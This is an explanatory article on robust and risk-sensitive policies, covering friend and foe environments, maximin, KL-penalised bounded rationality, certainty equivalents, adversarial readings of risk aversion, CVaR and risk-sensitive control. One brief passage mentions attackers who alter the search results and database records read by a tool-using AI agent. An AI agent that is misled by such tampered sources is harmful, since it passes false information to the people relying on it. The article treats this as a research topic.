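# Robust and risk-sensitive policies when an agent does not know whether its environment is friendly or hostile

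## Acting when the environment may help, ignore or oppose the agent

In decision theory and machine learning, an *agent* is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its *environment* is whatever else affects the result, such as a coin, a market, a team-mate or a rival. Some environments don't react to the agent, while others adapt to it in ways that help or harm it. The agent often has to act before it knows which kind it faces. *Robust* policies are meant to perform acceptably even in a bad environment. *Risk-sensitive* policies take into account the spread of possible results, or the worst of them, as well as the average. The two subjects are closely related, and a guessing game illustrates the problem they share.

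Two closed boxes stand on a table, and exactly one of them holds a reward worth 1. The agent may open one box. Whoever placed the reward either tossed a fair coin, or is a friend who predicts the agent perfectly and wants it to win, or is a foe who predicts it just as well and wants it to lose. The agent's average winnings are then:

| How the agent chooses | Random placement | Friend | Foe |
|---|---|---|---|
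| Always the same box | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| By tossing a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent can also randomize, opening box one with some probability p. The friend fills the box that the agent is more likely to open, so the agent wins with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The foe fills the other box, so the agent wins with the smaller probability. At p = 0.7, the agent wins with probability 0.7 with the friend and 0.3 with the foe. A more predictable agent does better with the friend but worse with the foe, so no value of p is best in both cases. If the box to fill is chosen at random, p makes no difference.

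The agent's choice therefore depends on the environment's *attitude*, meaning whether, and how strongly, the environment shifts its behaviour to raise or lower the agent's payoff. An agent can act on even rough beliefs about this attitude. It does better on average by sticking to one box if it thinks a friend is more likely than a foe, and by tossing the coin if it thinks a foe is more likely. The chance of random placement does not affect which option is better.

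The game is a simplified version of a test that Leike, Martic and colleagues built for *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), and its numbers depend on exactly what the predictor can foresee. The friend and the foe know the agent's *policy* (or strategy), the rule that gives the probability of each action, but they do not know how the coin will land. A foe who could foresee the toss would hold the coin-tosser to 0, and a friend who could foresee it would raise the coin-tosser to 1. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defends the weaker kind of prediction as more realistic for software, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while someone who knows its source code may be able to predict the probabilities it uses.

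Death in Damascus is an older version of the foe's game. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who has predicted the traveller's policy, is already on the way to one of the two cities. In one formalisation, Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. This Death is milder than the foe with the boxes, because a traveller who splits 70:30 survives 42% of the time against Death but would survive only 30% of the time against the foe. An even split is the only optimal policy against either opponent.

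### Payoffs, strategies and how far a strategy has moved

A *payoff*, or utility, is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If the agent opens box x with probability P(x), the environment fills box z with probability P(z), and U(x, z) is the payoff when they do so, then

expected utility = Σ P(x) P(z) U(x, z), summed over all pairs (x, z).

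In the two-box game, U is 1 when x and z match and 0 otherwise. An agent that opens box one 70% of the time, against an environment that fills box one 40% of the time, has an expected U of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. A strategy is *pure* if it doesn't randomise, such as always opening box one, and *mixed* if it does, such as flipping a coin to choose a box.

*Maximin* is a decision rule that doesn't require probabilities for the environments. The agent finds each policy's lowest expected payoff across the environments under consideration, then chooses the policy for which this payoff is highest. When the environment may be the friend, the foe or random placement, the lowest expected payoff is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is greatest at p = 0.5. The coin is therefore the maximin choice. It guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5, but gives 0.5 less than the best policy when the other party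 is a friend.

Game theory has long used maximin to define "adversary" precisely, but only for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, point out that in other games it is much less clear when to call a player adversarial, and that "indifferent" and "friendly" are just as hard to define in the usual terms. They base their own definition on how far each player can depart from what it would have done anyway.

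The yardstick for such departures is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a distribution P and a reference distribution Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)], summed over all options x.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when P and Q agree, and it grows as P puts weight on options to which Q gave little. Suppose the environment would, left to itself, fill the boxes with probabilities (0.4, 0.6). That is its *prior strategy*. Moving from this prior to (0.5, 0.5) gives

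0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.4) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.6) = 0.1116 − 0.0912 = 0.0204,

or about 0.020 nats. Always filling box one takes log(1 / 0.4) = 0.916 nats, some 45 times as much, and always filling box two takes 0.511, because the prior already leaned that way. A small shift is cheap, then, and full commitment is expensive, the more so when it goes against the prior. If the prior gives an option no probability at all, the divergence of any strategy that uses it is infinite.

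The KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of the two distributions matters. Swapping P and Q in the example gives 0.0201 instead of 0.0204. The difference is trivial here but can be very large when one of the distributions puts nearly all its probability on one outcome.

### Chance, unknown odds and unknown intentions

An agent that does not know where the reward is may be ignorant in different ways. Suppose a machine puts the reward in box one with probability 0.7 and in box two otherwise, and the agent knows this. The economist Frank Knight called chance with known odds "risk". The agent's best policy is to open box one every time, for an average reward of 0.7. Opening box one only 70% of the time, to match the machine's frequencies, yields 0.58. Randomising gains nothing here, because the machine's choice does not depend on what the agent does.

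Now suppose the machine fills box one with a fixed probability that the agent knows nothing about. This is *ambiguity*. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) also calls it Knightian uncertainty and defines it as the case in which the outcome distributions are unknown. Knight wrote of "far-reaching and crucial differences" depending on whether risk or ambiguity is present (quoted in *Uncertainty measures*, 2021).

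*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example of a slot machine with two arms, each of which pays 1 or nothing. The agent knows only that the first arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. A maximin agent compares the lowest probability for each arm and pulls the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. An agent that maximises expected utility needs a single probability distribution over those ranges, which the problem does not supply. It too pulls the second arm if it spreads its belief evenly, but it pulls the first if it concentrates its belief where the first arm is better. Theories of ambiguity disagree about whether the agent ought to have such a distribution at all.

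An agent that does not know its environment's intentions faces a further kind of uncertainty, because the location of the reward depends on the agent's own policy and the agent does not know in which direction. Decision analysts recognise this kind of uncertainty. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) reproduces a list by French that includes "uncertainty over how other actors will behave" alongside randomness and lack of knowledge.

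In a single round, the best policy may be exactly the same whether the agent faces unknown odds or a foe. If the chance that box one holds the reward could be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that opens box one with probability p is again guaranteed only the smaller of p and 1 − p as its chance of getting the reward, so maximin again recommends flipping a coin. Over many rounds, the best policies differ. If the odds are fixed, the agent can count how often each box held the reward, settle on the better one and do well. Against a foe, the same count is misleading. An agent that has always opened box one will have seen the reward in box two every time, but if it therefore switches to always opening box two, the foe will put the reward in box one.

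Aryal and colleagues face this problem in their own example, because they let an unknown and possibly adversarial mechanism change the odds at every step. Their agent stays with the second arm even if the first keeps paying better. They call this correct, since the first arm might pay well only until the agent switches to it. That defence is fair if such a mechanism could be at work. But if the first arm pays 0.7 and the second 0.4 whatever the agent does, the agent loses 0.3 a round for as long as it plays.

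### Intentions without a mind

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) ranks environments by how much they resist the learner. The weather is highly uncertain but not adversarial, whereas spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter, and some environments collaborate. A tool-using AI agent can be in a hostile environment without any sign of it. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) considers an attacker who cannot tamper with the agent itself but can alter the search results and database records it reads. Deferring to outside sources makes such an agent less likely to invent facts but more vulnerable to this attack, so how far it should defer depends on whether the source is friendly, indifferent or hostile.

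For the purpose of choosing a policy, an environment opposes the agent if it responds to the agent's policy in a way that lowers the agent's payoff, even if nobody in it intends harm. Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers do not know which style the car is using and treat it the same either way, so the trial may well favour caution. Once many such cars are on the road and have a reputation for caution, drivers cut in on them and refuse to give way, which makes trips longer and removes some of the safety gain. Bell and colleagues cite reports of real drivers bullying timid cars in this way.

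Ortega and Legg observe that an agent may also *impute* hostile or friendly intentions to an environment it does not know well. In their example, an agent has trained in a simulator that is wrong about the real world in ways nobody can list. The agent can assume that the errors will occur where they do the most harm and, in their words, "devise countermeasures ahead of time".

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) turned the idea into a training method. It pairs the learner with a second agent that tries to destabilize it and is rewarded only when the learner fails. The second agent can have powers that the learner lacks, such as suddenly changing the friction of a surface. The paper hypothesizes that a robot trained to handle these deliberate disturbances will also cope with unfamiliar surfaces, even though real surfaces are not hostile. This can hold only for the kinds of error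 that the opponent can produce.

### What the standard model leaves out

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a policy from the rewards that follow its actions. Its standard model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. At each step the agent observes the state, acts, collects a reward and moves to the next state. The two-box game with random placement is one of the smallest MDPs, with one state and two actions.

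Standard reinforcement learning leaves out unknown intentions because, in an MDP, the environment's response depends only on the state and the agent's action. A friendly or hostile environment responds to the agent's private strategy, so opening box one out of habit can lead to a different result from opening it because of a coin toss, a difference that an MDP cannot represent.

In an ordinary MDP, transitions and rewards do not depend on the agent's policy, and this omission affects which policies look sensible. Every MDP has an optimal policy that is pure, but every pure policy earns 0 against the foe. Work on *performative* reinforcement learning lets transitions and rewards vary with the policy that the agent deploys; *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the conventional model as the special case in which they stay fixed. If a predictor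 uses only the agent's past actions, as the friend and the foe of Leike and colleagues do, a modeller can still use an MDP by storing those actions in the state, but part of the state is then hidden from the agent.

Even safety research has mostly studied environments that do not react to the agent. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning from January 2017 to August 2022, excluding purely theoretical ones, and identified 178 separate sources of danger. It traced 151 of these to the environment's own objects and mechanics, 11 to the agent itself and only 16 to other actors. Some of the 16, such as the driving patterns of nearby cars, may not respond to the agent's policy, so the number of reactive dangers could be lower.

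## How limited information leads to risk-sensitive choice

An agent facing the machine that fills box one 70% of the time can settle on box one only after working out which box is better, and this takes time, memory and attention. That effort hardly matters with two boxes, but an agent with a million options, or a second to decide, has to act before it has compared them all. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that could not consider every escape route before a predator ate it.

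*Information-theoretic bounded rationality* is a theory of agents that can process only limited information. It measures how much thought went into a decision by the KL divergence between the agent's final strategy and its initial one. The theory bears on friendly and hostile environments because its central formula also gives the value of a gamble to an agent that likes or dislikes risk. Applying the formula to risk requires an assumption that does not follow from the limit on information.

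### Payoff minus the cost of information

Let q(x) be the probability of option x under the agent's prior strategy. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* models an actor with no resources to spend as one that simply samples its action from this prior. An agent that can think a little moves to the strategy p that maximises

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

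The first sum is the expected utility and the second is the KL divergence D(p‖q), so the expression subtracts 1/α units of payoff for every nat by which the agent departs from its prior. This penalty on information shrinks as α, the agent's *inverse temperature*, grows. Physicists call an expression of this form a free energy (theirs has the opposite sign), and the theory has kept the name. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that using a single number to sum up every limit on the agent's thinking is a strong assumption.

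The best strategy is

p(x) = q(x) exp(αU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ q(x) exp(αU(x)).

This is the *Gibbs distribution*, a close relative of the "softmax" rule in machine learning. The agent multiplies each prior probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the payoff, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why nothing does better, call this strategy g. Taking the logarithm of its definition and rearranging gives U(x) = (1/α) log [g(x) / q(x)] + (1/α) log Z. With that expression in place of U(x), the objective turns into

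(1/α) log Z − (1/α) D(p‖g).

For positive α, the agent's best choice is g, which reduces the divergence to its minimum, zero. The value of the decision after subtracting the information penalty is then (1/α) log Z.

In the 70:30 machine, box one pays 0.7 on average and box two pays 0.3. If the agent's prior strategy is to toss a fair coin, then at α = 5 the two factors are exp(3.5) = 33.1 and exp(1.5) = 4.5, so the agent opens box one with probability 33.1 / 37.6 = 0.88. Its average payoff is 0.6523. Subtracting the information term of 0.0656 leaves about 0.587, compared with 0.5 for tossing the coin. The choice also depends on the prior. An agent whose prior is to open box one only 10% of the time opens it 45% of the time at the same α. As α grows, both agents approach always opening box one, and as α falls to zero, both return to their priors.

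This agent's randomness is the part of its prior strategy that it could not change with its limited information, not an attempt to hide its choice from an adversary.

### What the penalty stands for

Ortega and colleagues derive the penalty from a model of search. An agent draws points at random from a large set until it hits a target. If each draw hits with probability r, the agent needs 1/r draws on average. They require the measure of search effort to depend only on r, fall as r rises, and add up when the agent searches in stages, such as finding the right shelf and then the right book. The only functions that meet these conditions have the form −(1/α) log r, which is 1/α times the logarithm of the expected number of draws. They also show that a search whose result is still uncertain takes more effort than the average over its possible results, and that the excess is exactly the KL penalty.

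Because the information cost grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, a search of a million draws costs only twice as much as a search of a thousand. The trade-off is different when each draw has a fixed cost. In an example from Ortega and Braun, an agent draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number so far. If each draw costs 0.02, the agent should stop after about 35 draws. Ortega and colleagues concede that it is unknown how information costs relate to the time and memory that a computer uses.

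The word "temperature" comes from a physical version of the argument, which records a choice as the position of a single gas molecule in a box. Confining the molecule to a fraction r of the box, at constant temperature, takes work proportional to −log r. A coin, a door or a train could record the same choice, but each has its own conversion rate between information and energy, and 1/α corresponds to that rate.

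The penalty can also represent limited deliberation, but the agent cannot simply add it to its own calculations. Deciding whether a thought is worth the resources it uses would itself use resources, as would deciding whether to make that decision, and so on without end. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, avoid this regress by supposing that the agent tries to maximise ordinary expected utility but runs out of resources partway. To an outside observer, the interrupted agent appears to have been trading utility against information. On this reading, the objective describes the agent's behaviour, and the agent need not know about it.

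The limit may instead lie in the channel between what the agent knows and what it does. Suppose the agent sees a signal before it acts. It uses none of the channel's capacity if it follows its prior strategy whatever the signal, and more if it tailors its response to each one. In *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun (2019) infer that people should use one stock response for a range of similar inputs when the loss in payoff is small. They test this with a task in which people judge how round an ellipse is and choose how precise an answer to give.

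The penalty's KL divergence form depends on the requirement that costs add up across stages, which *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* does not impose. The paper builds its costs from small transfers of probability between options, with additive costs as a special case. It also treats utility and probability as separate from the outset, whereas Ortega and colleagues define an option's utility as minus its search cost, up to a constant. A reader who rejects the additivity requirement can still use the KL penalty as a convenient model, but other penalties are also possible.

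### Deciding without checking every option

The formula for the Gibbs distribution contains Z, a sum over every option, and an agent that could compute Z would have no need of a theory of limited search. Fortunately, the agent only has to make one choice, and it can draw that choice from the right distribution without knowing Z. Ortega and colleagues use a standard method called *rejection sampling*:

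1. Draw an option x from the prior strategy q.
2. Look up the payoff U(x) of that option alone.
3. Accept x with probability exp(α[U(x) − U*]), where U* is a number at least as high as the best payoff. Otherwise, go back to the first step.

The probability of drawing and then accepting x is proportional to q(x) exp(αU(x)), so the accepted options follow the Gibbs distribution exactly. The average number of draws is exp(αU*) / Z. In the box example, with α = 5 and U* = 0.7, the agent always accepts box one and accepts box two with probability 0.135. It chooses box one 88% of the time, as before, after 1.8 draws on average. If it doesn't know the best payoff and sets U* = 1 to be safe, its choices follow the same distribution but take 7.9 draws on average.

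The method is useful when there are many options. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent with a million policies, whose payoffs were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, in random order. For these payoffs, the formulas above give an average of about 19 draws at α = 10 and a mean payoff of 0.89, compared with 0.33 for a policy picked at random. Raising α to 100 increases the average to about 199 draws and the mean payoff to 0.99. The figures would be practically the same with a billion policies, because they depend on the proportions of good and bad options, not their number.

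Those proportions can also be unfavourable. If one policy in a million yields 1 and the rest yield 0, an agent with α = 10 makes about 21,600 draws on average and still settles on a good policy only 2% of the time. It rejects almost every worthless policy it draws, but it draws so many that it usually accepts one before it finds a good one.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, offer a simpler picture, in which α is the number of options the agent samples before taking the best one. They prove that the gap between this rule and the Gibbs distribution shrinks exponentially as α grows. The two rules agree in the limit mainly because both always choose the best option, so I would not rely on this picture for small α.

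With moderate numbers, the two strategies give different results. The best of five draws depends only on how the options rank, so an agent with a fair-coin prior opens the better box 97% of the time, whether the boxes pay 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.51 and 0.49. The Gibbs strategy also depends on the difference between the payoffs, so at α = 5 it opens the better box 88% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second.

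### The same formula as the price of a gamble

Now let x be an outcome that the agent does not choose, such as the fall of a coin, and let q(x) be the agent's belief about how likely it is. With β in place of α, the value of the decision becomes

C = (1/β) log Σ q(x) exp(βU(x)).

Economists call C a *certainty equivalent*, the sure payoff that a decision-maker values as much as the gamble. Multiplying C by β and taking the exponential gives exp(βC), which equals the average of exp(βU(x)). An agent that judges payoffs on this exponential scale is therefore indifferent between the gamble and a sure payoff of C.

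As β goes to plus infinity, the largest payoff dominates the sum and C tends to the maximum. As β goes to minus infinity, the smallest payoff dominates and C tends to the minimum, however unlikely that payoff is, provided that q gives it some probability. Near β = 0, expanding the logarithm gives

C ≈ mean + (β/2) × variance,

where the variance is the average squared distance of the payoff from its mean. At β = 0 only the mean is left. A positive β adds value for spread and a negative β subtracts it. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, print the variance term with a minus sign, but this is a slip, since their own text has a negative β lowering the value of a variable payoff.

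A fair coin that pays 1 or 0 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Its value to agents with different β, and their choice between the coin and a sure 0.4, are:

| β | Certainty equivalent | Mean + (β/2) × variance | Coin or sure 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.069 | −0.75 | Sure 0.4 |
| −2 | 0.283 | 0.25 | Sure 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Coin |
| 2 | 0.717 | 0.75 | Coin |
| 10 | 0.931 | 1.75 | Coin |

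The agent switches from the coin to the sure payoff at a β of about −0.82. The approximation is tolerable at β = ±2 but useless at β = ±10, where it gives the coin a value outside the range of its possible payoffs.

The size of β can be interpreted only relative to the unit of payoff, because doubling every payoff has the same effect on choice as doubling β. To an agent with β = −2, a fair coin flip that pays 10 or nothing is worth 0.347, only slightly more than one that pays 1 or nothing. No prize, however large, can raise the value above (log 2)/2, which also rounds to 0.347. An agent whose β suits small stakes may therefore be far too cautious about large ones.

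The Gibbs formula also gives the beliefs that go with each value. At β = −2, the agent weighs the outcomes as if the coin paid out with probability 0.119 instead of 0.5. The mean payoff under this distorted probability is 0.119, and adding the information term, 0.328 / 2 = 0.164, gives the certainty equivalent of 0.283. At β = 2, the distorted probability of winning is 0.881.

### Where caution and hope come from

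Distorting the coin's odds from even to either 0.119 or 0.881 takes 0.328 nats of information. Suppose an agent knows only that the divergence of the true odds from even odds is at most 0.328 nats. Its expected payoff could then be anything from 0.119 to 0.881. The limit on information determines this range, but not whether the agent should plan for the bottom, the middle or the top of it. The sign of β specifies that choice.

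The extra assumption is explicit in Ortega and Braun's 2011 axioms. They require that utilities be real numbers that depend on probabilities, and that gains in utility add up. These requirements imply a logarithmic relation between utility and probability but do not determine its sign. The sign is positive under a further axiom that a decision-maker gives more probability to better events, and negative under an alternative axiom that an adversary does the reverse. Ortega and colleagues likewise derive their search cost only for positive α, then extend the formula to negative values.

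In the derivation of the Gibbs strategy, a negative inverse temperature makes the term −(1/α) D(p‖g) positive, so g becomes the strategy that minimizes the objective. For the agent's own actions, that would mean preferring the worst option, which Ortega and Braun call "anti-rational". A negative inverse temperature makes more sense for outcomes, where the agent values the gamble as though an opponent with limited means were choosing the outcome. With a positive β, the agent treats the environment's move as if it were partly its own. A wider spread of outcomes raises the gamble's value when β is positive and lowers it when β is negative, because it gives more scope to whoever is shifting the odds.

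An agent can be limited without being cautious, and cautious without being limited. Give it the choice between the coin and a sure 0.4, with an even prior over the two. The probability that it takes the coin depends on α and β separately:

| | β = −2 | β = 0 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| α = 5 | 36% | 62% | 83% |
| α → ∞ | 0% | 100% | 100% |

An agent with α = 5 and β = 0 turns down the coin 38% of the time. These refusals are mistakes due to limited deliberation and would become rarer if the agent had longer to think, though an observer who saw only one might attribute it to risk aversion. At β = −2, refusals become more frequent when the agent thinks longer.

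Experiments on people can partly separate risk sensitivity from random errors of choice. In *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2011) had participants choose between a movement that took a fixed effort and one whose effort varied. They held the variance constant and changed the mean effort of the variable movement until a participant chose each movement equally often. Someone who reaches that point only when the variable movement takes less effort on average is averse to risk, and someone who reaches it when the variable movement takes more is seeking risk. Random errors alone would not move the point in either direction.

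Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration*, looked for distorted beliefs more directly. Their subjects estimated a target's position from noisy feedback and combined the evidence roughly according to the rules of probability. When some responses carried larger penalties than others, subjects who were very uncertain about the target shifted towards responses with smaller penalties. This is consistent with a decision-maker that departs from its own model where the model is imprecise.

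People may differ in whether they seek out or avoid unknown odds. The model in *Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing* covers both cases with the same equations, using a positive temperature for people who seek out unknown odds and a negative one for people who avoid them. A researcher who uses the model has to estimate the sign of the temperature from each person's choices.

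## Risk aversion as planning against a limited adversary

An agent with β = −2 values a fair coin that pays 1 or nothing at 0.283, and weighs the outcomes as if the chance of winning were 0.119. An opponent would choose those odds if it could tamper with the coin to hurt the agent, but incurred a penalty for each nat by which it changed the odds. The same correspondence holds for every gamble and every negative β.

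### The adversary behind the certainty equivalent

Let p(x) be the agent's best estimate of the chance of outcome x, and q(x) the chance after the adversary has altered it. (The formula for the certainty equivalent used q for the agent's belief. From here on, q belongs to the adversary.) For negative β, the certainty equivalent is

C = the minimum, over all distributions q, of Σ q(x) U(x) + (1/|β|) D(q‖p).

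The adversary reduces the first term by moving probability towards bad outcomes, but this increases the second term by 1/|β| units of payoff per nat of distortion. A larger |β| lowers this penalty and so makes the adversary stronger.

The proof works like the one for the Gibbs strategy. Let g(x) = p(x) exp(−|β|U(x)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one, so that C = −(1/|β|) log Z. Writing U(x) in terms of g turns the quantity that the adversary minimises into

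C + (1/|β|) D(q‖g).

The adversary's best choice is therefore q = g, which makes the divergence zero and leaves C.

For the fair coin at β = −2, the adversary's options include:

| Chance of winning | Expected payoff | Charge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no tampering) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.041 | 0.341 |
| 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.164 | 0.283 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.247 | 0.297 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.347 |

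As the last row shows, the adversary can always rule out a win with log 2 nats, however large the prize, so the coin's value to this agent cannot exceed 0.347.

When β is positive, the same argument gives a maximum instead of a minimum, with the penalty subtracted, so a friend replaces the adversary.

An imaginary adversary differs from a fixed pessimistic belief because it responds to the agent's choice. An agent that simply believed heads had a chance of 0.119 would gladly bet on tails. The agent with β = −2 values a bet on either side at 0.283, because the adversary would shift the odds against whichever side the agent chose. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture on these preferences, stresses that the worst-case probabilities depend on both the utility function and the plan being evaluated. A sure payoff keeps its full value because changing the probabilities does not affect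 it.

### A charge or a budget

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent distinguish two ways of limiting the adversary. In their *multiplier* (or penalty) problem, the adversary can distort the odds by any amount but incurs a penalty for each nat of distortion, as above. In their *constraint* problem, it can distort the odds by up to η nats without penalty, but no more. In that case, the agent follows the maximin rule over all models within η nats of its own.

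Risk aversion and planning against a limited adversary can lead to the same policy. Suppose an agent with wealth 1 can stake any fraction of it, at even odds, on a coin that it believes lands heads 60% of the time, and its payoff is the logarithm of its final wealth. If the chance of heads is w, the best stake is 2w − 1, so an agent that trusts its estimate stakes 20%. With the risk-sensitivity parameter β at −1, the best stake is 10.1%, and the corresponding adversary lowers the chance of heads to 55.05%, a distortion of 0.0050 nats. An adversary with a budget of exactly 0.0050 nats would lower the chance to the same value, so the best stake would again be 10.1%. An agent that simply believed the chance was 55.05% would also stake 10.1%, so an observer who sees only the stake cannot tell whether the agent dislikes risk, distrusts its model or believes the chance of heads is below 60%.

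Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, show that for every plan that is best against an adversary with a given budget, there is a penalty per nat that makes the same plan best. The converse also requires that the result not depend on whether the agent or the adversary moves first. Under that condition, a plan that is best under a penalty is also best under a budget equal to the number of nats that the penalized adversary uses.

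The condition fails in a simple case. Suppose the agent chooses between the fair coin and a sure 0.2. At β = −2 the coin is worth 0.283, so the agent takes it, and the penalized adversary uses 0.328 nats to lower the chance of winning to 0.119. An adversary with a budget of 0.328 nats lowers the chance to the same 0.119, but the coin is then worth 0.119, so the agent takes the sure payoff. The order of moves matters here because a penalized adversary that had to commit first would stop at a chance of 0.2, below which the agent would switch to the sure payoff. The total of expected payoff and penalty would then be 0.296 instead of 0.283. If the agent could split its stake between the two options, it would put 69% on the coin, and the total would be 0.296 regardless of who moved first.

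When the order does not matter, the robust plan also has a Bayesian interpretation, as the ordinary best plan for someone who believes the worst-case odds, which are 0.5505 in the betting example. In the choice between the coin and a sure 0.2 at β = −2, no belief about the coin gives the robust plan this interpretation unless the agent is allowed to split its stake. The agent takes the coin, but it would refuse if it believed the worst-case chance of 0.119.

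Hansen and Sargent keep both versions because a charge is often easier to compute with, while a budget is easier to interpret. To find the plan for a given budget, a modeller can guess β, solve the problem with the corresponding charge, count the nats the adversary uses and adjust β until they match the budget. The resulting β applies only to that problem because, as QuantEcon points out, the charge that matches a fixed budget varies with the plan. If the fair coin pays 10 instead of 1, a budget of 0.328 nats corresponds to β = −0.2 instead of β = −2.

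### Capping each probability

CVaR, the average payoff over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, also corresponds to a limited adversary. If the fraction is 1/k, the adversary may multiply the probability of each outcome by at most k:

CVaR = the minimum of Σ q(x) U(x), over all distributions q with q(x) ≤ k p(x) for every x.

The adversary starts with the worst outcome, multiplies its probability by k, moves to the next worst and continues until it has assigned a total probability of one. It has then used the worst 1/k of the original distribution, so the expected payoff is the average over that part.

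For the worst 80% of the fair coin's outcomes, k is 1.25. The adversary raises the chance of losing from 0.5 to 0.625, which leaves an expected payoff of 0.375. Direct calculation gives the same result, since the worst 80% consists of the 50% of cases in which the coin loses and another 30% in which it wins, and 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) gives a shorter formula that multiplies the probability of every outcome in the worst part by k and drops the rest. The formula is exact only if those outcomes have a total probability of 1/k. It does not apply to this coin, because the worst 80% includes only part of the winning outcome.

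A cap and a KL budget affect the risk of rare disasters differently. With a budget of 0.328 nats, the adversary can raise the chance of losing on a fair coin from 0.5 to 0.881, a factor of less than two. With the same budget, it can raise the chance of a one-in-a-thousand disaster to about 9%, a factor of roughly 90. With a cap of k = 2, it could raise the chance of losing the coin flip to 1, but the chance of the disaster to only 0.2%. A designer who worries mainly about underestimated rare events would prefer the KL budget.

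Both a cap and a budget belong to a larger family. A *coherent* risk measure is one whose corresponding valuation of gambles satisfies four conditions:

- A gamble that pays at least as much in every outcome is worth at least as much.
- Adding a sure amount to every payoff adds the same amount to the value.
- Multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies the value by that number.
- Two gambles together are worth at least the sum of their separate values.

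With finitely many outcomes, a valuation meets these conditions exactly when it is the lowest expected payoff over some fixed set of distributions. Every coherent risk measure therefore corresponds to an adversary that can choose any distribution in a fixed set, but no others. Breuer and Csiszar credit the finite case to Artzner and colleagues, and refer to Delbaen and to Föllmer and Schied for the general case.

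A KL charge does not in general produce a coherent measure, because the charge stays the same when the stakes grow. The difference shows up when the coin's prize rises from 1 to 10:

| Limit on the adversary | Value if the coin pays 1 | Value if the coin pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge, β = −2 | 0.283 | 0.347 |
| Budget of 0.328 nats | 0.119 | 1.19 |
| Cap of 1.25 on each factor | 0.375 | 3.75 |

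Breuer and Csiszar note that the KL penalty still gives a *convex* risk measure, a wider class that allows any penalty on the adversary that rises at an increasing rate. Coherent measures are the special case where the penalty is either zero or infinite. For an agent whose stakes vary widely, a cap or budget on the adversary is the safer default, because the same setting gives the same attitude to risk whatever the size of the stakes.

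### From control theory to learning algorithms

Control engineers connected risk aversion to planning against a limited adversary decades before machine learning researchers took up the idea. Their standard problem has a system that responds linearly to its controls, a quadratic cost and normally distributed noise. According to Hansen and colleagues, Jacobson (1973) and Whittle (1981) started risk-sensitive control with such problems and showed that an engineer could compute the control rule by solving a game against a penalised opponent.

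Suppose a payoff is normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. For the adversary, shifting the mean down by m takes m²/8 nats, which is m² divided by twice the variance. At β = −1 the adversary minimises 10 − m + m²/8 and chooses m = 4. The mean falls to 6 and the penalty for the shift is 2, so the payoff is worth 6 + 2 = 8 to the agent. This equals the mean plus β/2 times the variance, a formula that is exact for a normal payoff but only approximate for the coin.

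With a quadratic loss, the adversary can become so strong that the problem has no solution. Let the payoff be −x², where x is a normal error with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the expected payoff is −1. The certainty equivalent is −1.39 at β = −0.25 and −2.01 at β = −0.4, and it falls without limit as β approaches −0.5. Beyond that point the penalty no longer restrains the adversary, and every option that leaves this error in place has a certainty equivalent of minus infinity. Control rules computed near the limit may be unreliable, because a small change in β or in the estimated noise can change the valuation enormously.

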